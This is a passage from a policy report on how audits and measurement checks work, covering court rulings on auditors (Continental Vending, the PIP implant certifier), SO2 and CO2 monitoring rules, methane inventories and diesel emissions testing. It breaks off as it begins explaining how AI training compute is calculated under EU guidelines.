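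Back-checks would therefore help some carbon projects much more than others. They suit cookstoves and rice fields, where an unannounced visitor can see whether a household uses the stove or a farmer has drained the field. For forests, most of the excess came from the baseline, so a second verifier using the same methodology would have reached nearly the same inflated number. Continuous monitors, which Gujarat later installed on many chimneys, take more readings than any back-checker could, but they too measure only what leaves the chimney. A compute audit has a different problem, because a finished training run leaves records but no ongoing process to measure.

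## Court rulings on whether following the procedure is enough

Records can expose a false claim long after the event, but only if an auditor has a duty to question them. Courts have had to decide how far that duty goes when the auditor has followed the profession's normal procedure. In an American criminal case over a vending machine company, three accountants argued unsuccessfully that they had kept to accepted accounting principles. In the litigation over French breast implants filled with unapproved silicone, the certifier argued that its job was to check the maker's procedures, not its products. That defence has succeeded in Germany but mostly failed in France.

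### The Continental Vending accounts

In *United States of America v. Carl J. Simon* (1969), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the convictions of accountants whose client was Continental Vending Machine Corporation. Continental's president, Harold Roth, also ran a small lender, Valley Commercial Corporation, from an office on Continental's premises. Continental lent money to Valley, which lent it to Roth, who used it to trade shares. By the end of September 1962, Valley owed Continental about $3.5 million and could not repay it because Roth could not repay Valley.

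Continental's auditors, Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, learned this before certifying the accounts in February 1963. They agreed to certify if Roth put up collateral. Note 2 to the accounts described the arrangement to shareholders.

| | Note 2 | What the jury could find the auditors knew |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | A "net amount", after subtracting what Continental owed Valley (roughly $2.9 million) | $3.9 million by the date of certification, with no right to subtract anything |
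| Collateral | "Certain marketable securities" worth more than the net amount | Worth just under $3.0 million, about 80% of it Continental's own shares and debentures |
| Use of the money | No mention | Roth had borrowed about the same sum from Valley and could not repay it |

The subtraction was wrong because Valley had pledged Continental's IOUs to two banks, so Continental still owed that money whatever happened to Valley. The collateral was a poor choice because it would lose its value in the situation it was meant to cover. Continental mailed the accounts on 20 February. Five days later the collateral was worth $395,000, and Continental soon went bankrupt.

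### The defence that the accounts followed accepted principles

Prosecutors charged Carl Simon, the partner in charge, and two colleagues with certifying accounts they knew to be misleading. Eight leading accountants testified for the defence. They conceded that the subtraction was an error but thought Note 2 otherwise followed generally accepted accounting principles, the profession's shared rules for preparing accounts. They said these principles did not require Continental to disclose what the collateral consisted of. Seven of the eight thought disclosing Roth's borrowing would have been inappropriate, partly because it would imply that auditors must trace every loan to an affiliated company, at great expense.

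The defence asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the accounts departed from accepted principles. The judge refused and told the jury that the "critical test" was whether the accounts as a whole "fairly presented" Continental's financial position and, if they did not, whether the auditors had acted in good faith. Proof that the auditors had complied with professional standards, the judge said, could be "very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive".

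The Second Circuit agreed. It accepted that auditors do not normally have to investigate what an affiliate does with a loan, but said that accepted accounting principles are guidance for the usual case, in which an accountant has no reason to doubt the managers' honesty. An auditor who has reason for doubt must investigate further, and one who finds that insiders have looted the company must disclose it unless the company has put the matter right. Otherwise, the judges wrote, public reliance on certification would be "a snare and a delusion".

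The ruling is limited in two ways. The crime required knowledge, so the ruling does not cover an auditor who honestly missed the problem. The court also rejected the experts' evidence "at least" where they relied on general professional judgement and could not point to a specific rule. A carbon verifier who passes an inflated baseline can usually point to one, because the approved methodology prescribes the formula. The court did not decide such a case.

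None of the three accountants stood to gain from the false accounts, and Continental was not an important client. The government suggested that they were protecting their firm's reputation, because the loans had worried its staff since 1958 and the previous year's accounts had not mentioned them. If so, paying the auditors independently, as in Gujarat, would not have removed the temptation. A new auditor, with no earlier opinions to defend, might have been more willing to report the problem.

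### What "present fairly" and "true and fair" add

An American auditor who gives a clean opinion typically states that the accounts "present fairly" the company's position in accordance with accepted principles. The wording could mean that the accounts are fair and also follow the principles, or that they are fair because they follow them.

Burton (1975), then chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, discussed both readings. He quoted David James, a partner at the audit firm Arthur Young, who thought that accepted principles usually give a fair answer, but that common sense should prevail when a combination of them produces an absurd one. Later that year, the profession chose a more cautious reading in a standard that told auditors to judge fairness within the framework of accepted principles. The profession reasoned that auditors would otherwise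 have no uniform standard to judge by, which is also the main argument for having carbon verifiers follow methodologies.

Critics thought this left the words with little practical effect. Sommer (1975), an SEC commissioner, gave the example of franchise and land development companies that recorded income when they signed a sale, although much of the money might arrive years later or never. Accepted principles allowed this at the time, and auditors usually gave these accounts clean opinions that said "fairly presented". Investors who relied on them were badly misled. In carbon credit terms, this was method error, and the auditors did not object to it despite the word "fairly".

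British law separates the two claims more clearly. Under the Companies Act 2006, the auditor must state whether the accounts give a "true and fair view" and, separately, whether the company prepared them properly under its accounting framework. Directors may not approve accounts unless they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view. If following a rule would prevent a true and fair view in special circumstances, they must depart from it as far as necessary and explain the departure, the reasons for it and its effect in a note.

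Lawyers have long disagreed about how much the phrase adds. Some give it its ordinary English meaning, while others take it mostly to mean compliance with the profession's standards. The disagreement rarely matters in practice because departures from the standards are rare, and international accounting standards allow them only in "extremely rare" circumstances. Still, the override gives an auditor a legal basis for telling a client to depart from a rule. A carbon verifier has no clear equivalent when the rule is an approved baseline formula.

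### How auditors test estimates

Many figures in company accounts are estimates, such as how much of a loan the borrower will repay. Current American and international auditing standards require the auditor to test an important estimate in at least one of three ways:

- look at what happened between the balance sheet date and the auditor's report, for example whether the borrower paid
- test how the company made the estimate, including its method, data and assumptions
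- develop an independent estimate and compare the two

An auditor can meet the standards by testing the company's own process, without making an independent estimate. ISO 14064-3 is stricter as written because it requires such an estimate for material figures.

The Valley loan illustrates why the choice of test matters. Simon first wanted Valley's own accounts, the obvious evidence on whether it could repay, but Roth kept saying they weren't ready. Simon then agreed to certify without them if there was adequate collateral, so the audit depended on phone calls to the banks and brokers holding Roth's securities. Kaiser, one of the other two defendants, had notes suggesting that lenders already had claims on some of those securities, but he did not tell the Lybrand employee who listened in while Roth made the calls.

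### The breast implants and their certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. Under the EU medical device directive then in force, it could not sell them without the approval of a notified body, a private firm designated by a government to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses the notified body, much as a carbon developer chooses a verifier. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 TÜV Rheinland also certified the implants' design, which specified a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil.

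From October 2002, PIP filled many breast implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, TÜV's 13 checks at the company between 1997 and 2010 found no breach. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then PIP had sold about a million implants, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast* (2024).

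The PIP failure was different from a bad carbon methodology. The approved design was presumably fine, but PIP did not follow it, so the certificate rested on what this report calls an input error. A laboratory test of a finished implant could have served as a reference measurement. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that the company's role under the regulations was to verify procedures, "not to test the final products", and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. The French criminal courts found that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland as well as the patients.

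### *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had inspected delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

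The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) states that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, the body must take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations.

The judges also held that the notified body's involvement is meant to protect patients, who are not its clients. The ruling made it harder for a certifier to argue that it owed duties only to the manufacturer. But it did not give patients an automatic right to damages, because national law determines when a certifier has to pay.

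In June 2017, the German Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim, as reported in DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017). According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), more than 240 German decisions have dismissed similar claims, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected claims.

### The French judgments

French courts disagreed with one another for a decade, in several parallel cases.

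| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland is liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No fault, reversing the Toulon decision |
| October 2018 | France's highest civil court | Sets aside the 2015 decision and orders a rehearing in Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Finds for TÜV Rheinland in another case |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable, in a case with thousands of claimants |
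| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | France's highest civil court | Upholds the finding of fault in the February 2021 case but sets aside the period of liability |

The 2015 decision rested on the narrow view of a certifier's job. FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* reports that the appeal judges found no obligation to take samples or test implants. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described its later ruling as the first by an appeal court to recognise TÜV's liability. The court admitted 13,456 claimants and ordered an initial payment of €3,000 to each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

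The reasoning that survived is in the May 2023 judgment of the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during their visits from November 2004 onwards. They told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but had not falsified its NuSil purchase figures. These fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel while making about 20,000 implants.

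TÜV Rheinland argued that comparing gel purchases with implant production was complex, since PIP bought many materials for many products and might have had stocks or cancelled orders, and that a certifier did not have to attempt it without a prior sign of trouble. This objection would be reasonable for a small discrepancy, but not for a full year of production without a single purchase of the approved gel. The judges accepted the appeal court's view that this was an obvious anomaly, and therefore itself a sign of trouble. It justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew that auditors were coming. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

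This reasoning applies the EU court's rule without creating a general duty to examine records. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) makes the same point about the 2018 decision, which depended on the auditors' statement that they had checked the raw material records. One drawback is that an auditor who never opened the purchasing file could claim to have had no warning. The French courts did not have to address this excuse because reviewing purchases was a normal part of the audit.

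The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants certified from April 2001, although PIP began using the unapproved gel only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. If liability starts when the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy, earlier victims may get nothing from the certifier.

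Later rulings have reached similar conclusions. Implant-Register reports that in January 2024 a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) cites two further 2024 judgments of the Cour de cassation, which held that the certifier could be liable because it should have carried out unannounced or specially prompted inspections.

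### How EU device law changed

EU lawmakers also addressed the duty to test through legislation. Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced the revision of the EU's device rules. The resulting regulation, adopted in 2017, replaced the directive. The Council of the European Union describes the current rules as a more rigorous system for checking quality, safety and performance.

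The regulation as adopted directly addresses the weaknesses in PIP's audits. Notified bodies must make unannounced visits at random, at least once every five years, and test a sample of devices from the production line or the market. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantity of materials bought or made matches the number of finished devices, a check that would have caught PIP in 2004.

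Under the directive, TÜV Rheinland could argue about whether the purchasing figures were suspicious enough to require action. Today, a notified body that skips the comparison has missed a required step, which a supervisor can prove much more easily. This part of the accuracy audit is now a procedure, so a conformity audit of the notified body can show whether it was done.

### Wording, testing and warnings

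The words an auditor signs affect what counts as a defence. In *Simon* the auditors had certified that the accounts presented the company's position fairly, so the jury could ask whether this was true. If they had certified only that the accounts followed a list of rules, compliance would have been close to a complete defence. Under the Illinois audit clause, an auditor reports whether an AI developer "has substantially complied", which is closer to the second kind of statement.

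An auditor can still be found at fault when its certificate is narrowly worded. TÜV Rheinland had approved a quality system and a design and had never claimed to have tested the implants, but the French courts found it at fault because the directive required it to act on warnings, whatever the certificate's wording.

The American judges accepted that auditors ordinarily need not follow a loan beyond the affiliate, and the EU judges accepted that certifiers ordinarily need not test devices. This sensibly limits costs, but it means a general duty to test usually has to come from whoever writes the rules.

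The courts agreed most clearly that an auditor who sees evidence of a serious problem must do more than the usual procedure requires. Drafters of new audit mandates can copy this obligation. In these cases, the evidence pointed to dishonesty by the client or a breach of the approved design. No court in either line of cases held an auditor liable for correctly applying an approved method that was itself wrong. It is uncertain whether a court would require a forest carbon verifier to do more after seeing that a developer's model barely reproduces past deforestation, since that is evidence of a problem with the method.

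These cases show what courts can require of auditors, but very little about how often auditors meet those requirements. They reached court because a company collapsed or patients were harmed, so they are far from a random sample of audits. The outcomes were also less certain than the holdings suggest. The *Simon* jury reported a deadlock before it convicted, and the trial judge would have been more lenient. German and French judges applied the same EU ruling to the same certifier and reached opposite results.

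Liability also takes a long time to settle. PIP changed its gel in 2002, inspectors discovered the change in 2010, and French courts were still ruling on compensation in 2024. An auditor who asks an awkward question may therefore annoy the client immediately, while the penalty for not asking is uncertain and perhaps twenty years away.

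## Measurement checks in emissions rules: smokestacks, methane and diesel cars

The EU's device rules now make certifiers compare a company's purchases with its output. Environmental regulators go further in some cases, requiring regular tests of a reported quantity against a reference measurement. These tests have worked fairly well for American power plants. Methane inventories long had no such check. European diesel cars were tested, but software in the cars could recognise the test.

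### How American power plants measure sulphur dioxide

Since 1995, large coal-fired power plants in the United States have had to hold one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide (SO2) they emit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the monitoring rules, 40 CFR Part 75, in 1993. According to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), several later trading programmes also use these rules, and most plants comply by running continuous monitors.

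A continuous monitor for SO2 has two main instruments. One draws gas from the stack and measures its SO2 concentration, and the other measures how fast the gas is flowing. Every hour, the plant's computer multiplies the two:

SO2 (pounds per hour) = 1.66 × 10^-7 × concentration (parts per million) × flow (standard cubic feet per hour)

A smokestack that emits 50 million cubic feet of gas an hour, with sulfur dioxide at 400 parts per million, releases 3,320 pounds (1.66 tons) of sulfur dioxide an hour. The calculation multiplies the readings from a concentration monitor and a flow monitor, so an error in either carries through to the total. If both read 5% low, the total is almost 10% low.

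Every day the plant feeds the analyser gas of known concentration, and every quarter it repeats this at several concentrations. An error above 5% in the quarterly test puts the monitor "out of control", according to EPA's *Bias and Quality Assurance Programs* (2015). EPA (2023) also lists mandatory leak tests and comparisons of gas flow with the plant's output. These checks could all pass even if the probe were in a part of the stack where the gas is unusually clean. Part 75 requires a probe location that represents the unit's total emissions, and the plant has to show this by passing a relative accuracy test audit.

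### A relative accuracy test, worked through

In a relative accuracy test, a crew brings its own equipment to the plant and measures the gas in the stack while the plant's monitor is running. The crew follows a reference method that the EPA has specified in detail. EPA's *Overview Accuracy Precision and Bias in Continuous Emission Monitoring Systems* (2015) requires at least nine pairs of readings. The crew may take more and reject up to three, as long as nine remain. This protects the plant somewhat against a bad run, but also gives it some room to drop unfavorable ones. Tests are due every two operating quarters, or every four if the monitor is accurate enough.

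Invented readings for one SO2 monitor, in parts per million, might look like this:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference method | 400 | 410 | 395 | 405 | 390 | 415 | 400 | 385 | 400 | 400 |
| Plant's monitor | 380 | 398 | 377 | 397 | 374 | 391 | 386 | 365 | 388 | 384 |
| Difference | 20 | 12 | 18 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 14 | 20 | 12 | 16 |

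The crew then calculates relative accuracy, where a lower figure is better:

relative accuracy = (|mean difference| + confidence coefficient) / mean reference reading

1. The standard deviation of the nine differences is 5.
2. The confidence coefficient allows for chance variation between runs. It equals 2.306 × 5 / √9 = 3.84, where 2.306 is the standard statistical multiplier for nine runs.
3. Relative accuracy is (16 + 3.84) / 400 = 5.0%.

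The pass mark for an SO2 monitor is 10%, so this one passes. But it reads 4% low on average, and without a correction a plant that emits 10,000 tons a year would surrender 400 too few allowances. Part 75 therefore adds a bias test. If the monitor reads low on average by more than the confidence coefficient (here 16 against 3.84), the plant must multiply its later readings by a correction factor. The factor in this example is 1 + 16/384 = 1.042, which raises the average reading from 384 to 400. Part 75 has no matching correction for a monitor that reads high, so a plant that wants to stop surrendering too many allowances has to fix the instrument.

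The test is in one way a better check than the back-checks in Gujarat, because both instruments sample the stack at the same time, so day-to-day variation in emissions does not affect the comparison. However, the plant knows exactly when the crew is coming, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers arrived unannounced.

The reference method can be wrong too. In the 1990s, plant owners complained that the standard method overstated flow when gas swirled in the stack. The EPA approved additional flow methods in 1999. Before then, an operator who adjusted a monitor to agree with the reference would have copied the error and passed the check.

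*Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (Ackerman and Sundquist, 2008) gives some idea of the remaining uncertainty in plant emissions figures. One federal dataset relied heavily on stack monitors and the other on fuel records. National totals for 2004 differed by only 3.5%, but the figures for individual plants differed by 16.9% on average. The comparison does not show which dataset was wrong, and some of the gap may come from reporting mistakes rather than instruments. Still, a 10% pass mark in a short test does not guarantee that two official figures for a plant's whole year will agree within 10%.

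### Uncertainty tiers in EU emissions trading

Under the EU's emissions trading system, factories and power plants surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) they emit. Most calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn, since nearly all of its carbon leaves as CO2. They multiply the amount of fuel by an emission factor (the CO2 released per unit of fuel) and adjust for carbon that did not burn.

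The current rules (EUR-Lex, 2025) set "tiers" of maximum uncertainty for the inputs to an emissions calculation. An operator can instead measure CO2 in the stack, for which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (European Commission, 2018) sets a separate scale.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of fuel burned | ±7.5% | ±5% | ±2.5% | ±1.5% |
| CO2 measured in the stack | ±10% | ±7.5% | ±5% | ±2.5% |

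Larger installations must normally use the highest tier for their main fuels, but can use a lower one if they show that the highest is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. At least once a year, an operator that relies on its own meters must adjust the meters' calibration results for wear in use and compare them with the permitted uncertainty.

Operators that measure CO2 in the stack must generally also calculate it from fuel as a cross-check. The calculation does not have to meet any tier, and the article that requires it sets no maximum gap between the two results. The rules are stricter when one installation pipes CO2 to another and both measure it. If the instruments' uncertainty can explain the difference, both must report the average. Otherwise, they must agree on a figure by making conservative adjustments, which the authority must approve.

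### Keeping a wrong number apart from a broken plan

Each operator writes a monitoring plan, and a public authority approves it. An accredited verifier then checks the annual report under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), which distinguishes three kinds of problem:

- A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, beyond the uncertainty that the tiers allow.
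- A non-conformity is a departure from the approved monitoring plan or the plant's emissions permit.
- Non-compliance is a breach of the monitoring regulation itself.

If a plan requires a plant to weigh its coal on one scale but staff use a newer, equally accurate one, this is a non-conformity, though the tonnage is still right. If staff follow the plan but leave one delivery out of the annual total, the report contains a misstatement.

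A verifier can approve a report only if it has no material misstatements. A non-conformity also blocks approval if it leaves too much doubt about the reported emissions. The materiality level is 5% of reported emissions for small and medium installations and 2% for those in the largest category. A verifier may treat a smaller error as material if its nature justifies this.

In carbon crediting, the approved methodology largely determines what counts as an error. EU verifiers have more scope to find errors, because they must report a monitoring plan that breaks the regulation, even if the authority approved it. This requirement would not catch a flaw in the regulation itself.

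The tolerances for uncertainty and misstatement can add up. A plant reporting a million tonnes might have a fuel meter that is 1.5% off and uncorrected mistakes of just under 2%, so the figure could be wrong by nearly 35,000 tonnes without failing either test. That error is far smaller than the overstatement in forest credits.

The verifier traces reported figures to their source, recalculates them, compares them with outside data and visits the site, but does not usually repeat the measurements. For airlines, the verifier must compare reported fuel use with fuel purchases; a similar comparison would have exposed PIP's gel. These checks rely on accredited laboratories and honest meter readings. Operators also hire their own verifiers, a weakness shared with carbon crediting, although the quantity being verified is much easier to determine.

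### Why methane inventories came out too low

Calculating from fuel works for CO2 but not for methane, the main component of natural gas. Methane escapes through leaks, faulty valves and flares that have gone out, and a company's records of gas produced may not show the loss. Companies and governments have traditionally estimated it by counting equipment:

methane emitted = number of items of each type × standard emission factor for that type, added over all types

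A methane estimate that multiplies the number of well sites by an emission factor can be far too low even when the count and arithmetic are correct, because the factor itself can be too low. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 well sites, 990 each leak 1 kilogram an hour and ten each leak 200. The total is 2,990 kilograms an hour, or about 3 per site. If researchers set the emission factor by measuring 30 sites at random, they have about a 74% chance of missing all ten large leaks and estimating the average at 1 kilogram, about a third of the true figure.

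Real oil and gas fields behave similarly. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combines 15 campaigns in which aircraft carried methane plume sensors over six regions that produced 52% of US onshore oil and 29% of gas. Because the sensors miss small leaks, the researchers estimated those with simulations based on ground measurements.

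Measurements showed that an average of 2.95% of the gas produced escaped, roughly three times the government's inventory estimate. Regional rates ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%. In 11 of the 15 measurement campaigns, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of well-site emissions.

Satellites give a less detailed but broader check. *Quantifying methane emissions from the largest oil-producing basin in the United States from space* (Zhang et al., 2020) used 11 months of satellite data to estimate methane emissions from the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. The result, 2.7 million tonnes a year, was more than twice the estimates from inventories based on equipment counts.

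Aerial surveys can overstate average emissions over a full day because aircraft fly in daylight, when crews do maintenance that releases gas. The six regions may not represent the rest of the country, and the estimate for small leaks depends on a model. These problems could account for some of the gap, but it is hard to explain a threefold difference by timing alone when satellites also show large excesses. Neither aerial nor satellite surveys are a good way to settle a 5% dispute about one site on one day.

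### Reconciling leaks with whole-site measurements

A company can improve its estimate by measuring the leaks it knows about, but this misses the ones it doesn't. The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership (OGMP 2.0), a voluntary reporting scheme under the UN Environment Programme, therefore has five reporting levels:

1. One figure for all the methane from an asset or country.
2. Separate figures for broad categories of emissions.
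3. Figures for each type of source, using generic emission factors.
4. Figures for each type of source, using measurements or factors specific to the company's equipment.
5. The same figures, reconciled with independent measurements of whole sites.

At Level 5, the company adds up its source estimates for a site and compares the total with a site measurement, such as one taken by drone or aircraft. If the measurement is higher, the company has to look for the reason, which might be an unlisted leak, a poor emission factor or a flight at an unrepresentative time. Replacing the lower figure with the higher one would not be enough, because the company would still not know what to repair.

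The EU's 2024 methane regulation made a similar process compulsory for oil and gas operators in Europe. It first required estimates based on generic factors, then measurements of individual sources, and from early 2027 it also requires site-level measurements. Operators must investigate significant discrepancies between the source-level and site-level figures. The regulation does not set a single percentage that counts as significant. This is sensible because site measurements vary so much, but it lets operators argue that a gap is not significant.

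Importers were supposed to follow. According to the European Commission's *Methane emissions*, they would have had to show from January 2027 that their fuel came from a country with equivalent rules, or from producers reporting at OGMP Level 5 with verification. The Corporate Law Journal's *The EU Blinks on Methane* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that about 7% of world oil and gas production meets the required standard. Refiners and importers, who wanted the rules changed, warned that up to 43% of the EU's gas imports and 87% of its crude oil imports could fail to comply, the trade publication Argus reported.

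As energy prices rose in 2026, the EU postponed the import rules in stages. In July, the Commission advised governments to suspend penalties from 2027 through 2029 (Global ELR, *EU Methane Regulation European Commission Recommends Delaying Penalties*, 2026). The advice was not binding, and the obligations stayed in force. In October, the Commission proposed a one-year delay for importers. On 19 November, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a two-year delay, so the monitoring rules for imports would start in January 2029. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) adds that reporting of methane intensity, the methane released per unit of energy, would move to August 2030 for importers and EU producers alike. Both institutions still had to approve the deal formally.

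The deal keeps the reconciliation requirement for European operators. But if governments follow the July advice, an operator that fails to reconcile its figures may face no fine until 2030. By January 2028, the Commission must also review whether there are enough verifiers to check that emissions reports conform. Those checks would probably be much less useful without the site measurements behind the reports.

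### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. The Euro 6 standard, which applied to new types of car from September 2014, cut the EU limit for diesels from 180 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. To approve a model, testers ran a car on rollers through a fixed 20-minute pattern of speeds and analysed the exhaust. The instruments were accurate, but they measured emissions on that pattern rather than on the road, where the public cared about them.

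Researchers could compare diesel cars' laboratory results with their emissions on the road once portable analysers became small enough to carry in a car. In *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars* (2014), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, collected road measurements from 15 cars. Their NOx emissions averaged about seven times the Euro 6 limit.

The group also paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. One mostly met the US limit, but two Volkswagens exceeded it by 5 to 35 times. After American regulators pressed for an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software detected laboratory tests and applied the full emission controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

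Volkswagen's fraud explains only part of the gap. Many other manufacturers reduced emission controls outside a certain temperature range. They said this protected the engine, and EU law allowed reduced controls for that purpose in limited circumstances. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a carmaker could not rely on this exception if the controls would be reduced for most of the year under normal driving conditions. Until then, manufacturers could argue that they had followed the rules. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would have given the same low reading.

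### The on-road test and its margin

From September 2017, new types of car in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust. The analyser is less accurate than laboratory equipment, so the rules multiply the limit by a "conformity factor".

| New types of car from | Conformity factor | Permitted NOx on the road |
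|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The first factor was much larger than the instrument's error could justify, a compromise that gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it, and in 2018 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had no power to loosen the limit in this way. In 2022, after the factor had already fallen, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment because the cities were not entitled to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the factor was lawful.

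Even the generous first version of the on-road test was a great improvement, since cars had been emitting several times the limit. Diesels approved under the test have generally been much cleaner in use than the first Euro 6 models. The test still covers only a specified range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a car could emit more outside those conditions. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check a minimum number of cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations, and the Commission can run its own tests.

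### Missing and falsified readings

A monitor breakdown can hide a lot of pollution, so both the American and EU rules penalize missing data. Under the EU rules, an operator fills a gap in concentration data with the average plus twice the standard deviation. If the average is 300 and the standard deviation 40, each missing hour counts as 380. Under the American rule, Part 75, the penalty grows as a monitor's record worsens. A plant with a reliable monitor can fill a short gap with the average of the hours on either side, but one whose monitor works less than 80% of the time must report the highest level the unit could plausibly emit.

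This removes most of the incentive to switch the monitor off, but creates one to invent readings. China's carbon market set a high default value for the carbon content of coal to encourage power plants to have their coal tested. A plant without test results could save a lot of money by fabricating them. In March 2022, China's environment ministry accused four consulting and testing firms of helping companies falsify data, including by tampering with coal samples and test reports.

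Tampering with a monitor is hard to catch with scheduled tests, because the operator can undo it beforehand. In 2016, the owner and the manager of the Berkshire Power plant in Massachusetts pleaded guilty to tampering with its emissions monitors several years earlier, while the plant was subject to Part 75. The EPA also audits the electronic data that plants submit and trains state inspectors to do the same. These audits may reveal readings that are suspiciously steady or inconsistent with the fuel burned.

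An outside measurement that the operator cannot alter is a stronger check. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared stack monitors with satellite data after stricter limits took effect in July 2014. The satellite data broadly confirmed the falls that plants reported where the new limits were moderate, but not the large falls reported in the regions with the toughest limits. Satellites measure whole areas rather than single stacks, so this mismatch does not prove that any one plant misreported, but a regulator can use it to decide where to send inspectors.

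### What a measurement rule has to specify

These rules differ mainly in four respects.

| | Defined quantity | Reference | Tolerance | If the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power plants | SO2 leaving the stack | Test crew's instruments in the same stack | 10% | Correct low readings upwards, or use substitute data |
| EU emissions trading | CO2 over the year | Calibrated meters and a second calculation | Tiers, plus 2% or 5% for misstatements | Correct the report or lose the clean opinion |
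| Methane in the EU | All methane from a site | Measurement of the whole site | No fixed percentage | Investigate and reconcile |
| Diesel cars | NOx per kilometre on the road | Portable analyser | 10% above the limit | No approval |

A check has to measure the quantity people care about. For years, Europe measured diesel cars' emissions precisely, but in laboratory tests rather than on the road. After the EU changed the definition to include on-road driving, a less accurate instrument produced far more useful results.

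The claimant must not control the reference measurement, but a rough one can be enough, as in the invented forest example. Aircraft surveys with wide uncertainty showed that methane inventories were several times too low. A calibrated fuel meter is much more precise, but it doesn't protect against falsified readings.

The tolerance should be based on the error of the reference measurement. The 2.1 factor for diesel cars also included a political concession, which made it hard to tell a measurement problem from a lenient limit. A tolerance also needs a rule for errors that consistently run in one direction. Part 75 allows an error of up to 10% but corrects a monitor that consistently reads low, so a plant cannot gain by under-reporting within the margin. Without that correction, a claimant can stay on the favourable side of a symmetrical margin every year.

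Finally, somebody must be required to act on a disagreement by a deadline, with a penalty for failing to do so. If their monitor fails, American plants can no longer use its data, which costs them money immediately. European methane operators have to reconcile their figures, but many may face no fine for several years if they don't. A regulator who wants to copy the American approach for AI training compute would first need to find a suitable measuring instrument.

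## How far a rule-following compute figure can differ from the operations performed

A test crew can't check training compute by placing a second instrument beside the developer's, as it can with smokestack emissions. Developers calculate training compute from a formula, using records of the run or, before it starts, their plans for it. The European Commission's guidelines describe two formulas. A developer can apply either one as written and still report a figure far from the number of operations the chips performed. Part of the difference is error, and the rest arises because the legal definition leaves out some of those operations.

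### The formula that starts from the chips

The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in operations per second.
- U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips achieved.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

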